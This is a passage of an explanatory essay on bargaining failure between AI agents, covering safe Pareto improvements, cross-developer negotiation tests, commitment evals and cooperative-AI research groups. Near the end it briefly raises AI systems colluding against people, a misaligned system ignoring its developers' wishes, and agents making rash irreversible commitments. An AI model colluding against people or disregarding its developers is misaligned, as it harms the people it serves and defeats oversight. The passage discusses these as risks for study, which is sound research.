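A safe Pareto improvement is a fallback designed to make a clash less harmful without giving either side a reason to change its demands. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Two drivers get −9 each if neither swerves, 3 each if both do, and 5 and 1 if only one does. Before playing, they sign a contract that moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so a clash gives them −2 each instead of −9. If both refuse to swerve, a lottery makes them swerve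 anyway seven times in twelve. The contract improves the other outcomes by using an option with a larger total payoff, which one driver would choose only if the other paid it to. Since every payoff changes by the same formula, each driver should choose as before, and they don't have to agree on who ought to swerve. Whether each side would want to sign is an open question. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that agents would each want to adopt one kind of fallback under certain conditions, including that they commit simultaneously and can verify how the other would have bargained without it. If those conditions fail, one side may fear that the other will demand more because failure has become less harmful, or the two may insist on different fallbacks. The fallback in their proof also guarantees only that neither side does worse than if it had given in completely. That guarantee could matter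 a great deal in a war, but it would not help A and B, who get zero from an impasse anyway.

### Testing separately trained agents

Many existing tests of language-model negotiators pair copies of the same model. To learn whether independently developed systems are compatible, researchers would have to pair agents from different developers. Torges suggests tournaments between laboratories, or a rule that developers must test each new system against existing ones in a closed environment. Such a rule might lead later developers to adapt their systems to the first one, but it would also give every developer a reason to deploy first.

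Changing one condition at a time would help to separate the causes of failure:

| Comparison | What more failures in the second case would suggest |
|---|---|
| Agents trained together, then agents trained apart | Incompatible rules or expectations |
| Known reservation values, then hidden ones | Private information |
| No way to make binding demands, then a reliable way | Colliding commitments |
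| A small loss from impasse, then a large one | Agents that don't become more careful as the stakes rise |

Researchers would need to record impasse, delay and lost value separately. When information is hidden, they should compare the results with the best that any procedure could achieve, as Larsen did for used-car sales. High stakes are the hardest condition to reproduce. A model that takes risks with imaginary territory might be more or less careful with real territory.

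In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) explains what he would count as a clear mistake about commitments, such as recommending an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives. He wants to test whether models make such mistakes, first in conversations, then in negotiations where models delegate to other agents, and later in richer simulations. He acknowledges that the mistakes may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and that results from current models may not carry over to later ones.

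### Who is working on this?

The broadest research agenda is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues. It divides the field into four areas: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. It aims to help agents cooperate better whatever their goals are, rather than to make them kinder.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity set up in 2021, funds research of this kind. It has helped run contests in which agents must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, including a 2024 contest for language-model agents with haggling among its scenarios. Its 2025 report on risks from groups of AI systems lists conflict, miscoordination and collusion as the three main kinds of failure.

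The Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates more on bargaining failure. Clifton wrote its first agenda on the subject in 2019, and its researchers later worked on normative disagreement, conditional disclosure and fallback agreements. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the center held a workshop in February on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely, published a new agenda in April, and was building a benchmark of how well models reason about these improvements. The update describes very limited capacity as the main constraint on progress. The center has since posted a short report on its first tests of whether models would make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements.

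### Is the work premature or redundant?

Aligned AI systems might still need this work. One objection is that an AI that did what its principal wanted would avoid conflicts the principal would regret, but Torges answers with the example of the Cuban missile crisis. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet came close to starting one. Two AI agents that faithfully served those governments could have made the same mistakes. An aligned AI could ask its principal before doing anything irreversible, but this helps only if there is time to ask and the principal can judge the commitment.

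It might also be better to postpone this research, because future AI assistants could do it much faster than people can. DiGiovanni partly agrees. He expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default and wants to prepare to hand much of the research to AI. But he argues that an AI or its developers might make a hasty commitment first and lose the option to use them. In his April agenda, he reported that models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material, though newer models may already do better.

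Acting early has its own risks. Training meant to prevent rash commitments could change how a system bargains in unintended ways. This is one reason DiGiovanni focuses on narrow, clear mistakes. Better cooperation between AIs could also help them collude against people.

A manual on bargaining would probably have little influence on a misaligned system that ignores its developers' wishes. Simpler measures might still work. For example, developers could stop selecting agents by how far they beat their opponents, since such selection can produce spiteful preferences. Clifton proposes finding and removing training environments that encourage these preferences, as long as this doesn't make the agents less competitive.
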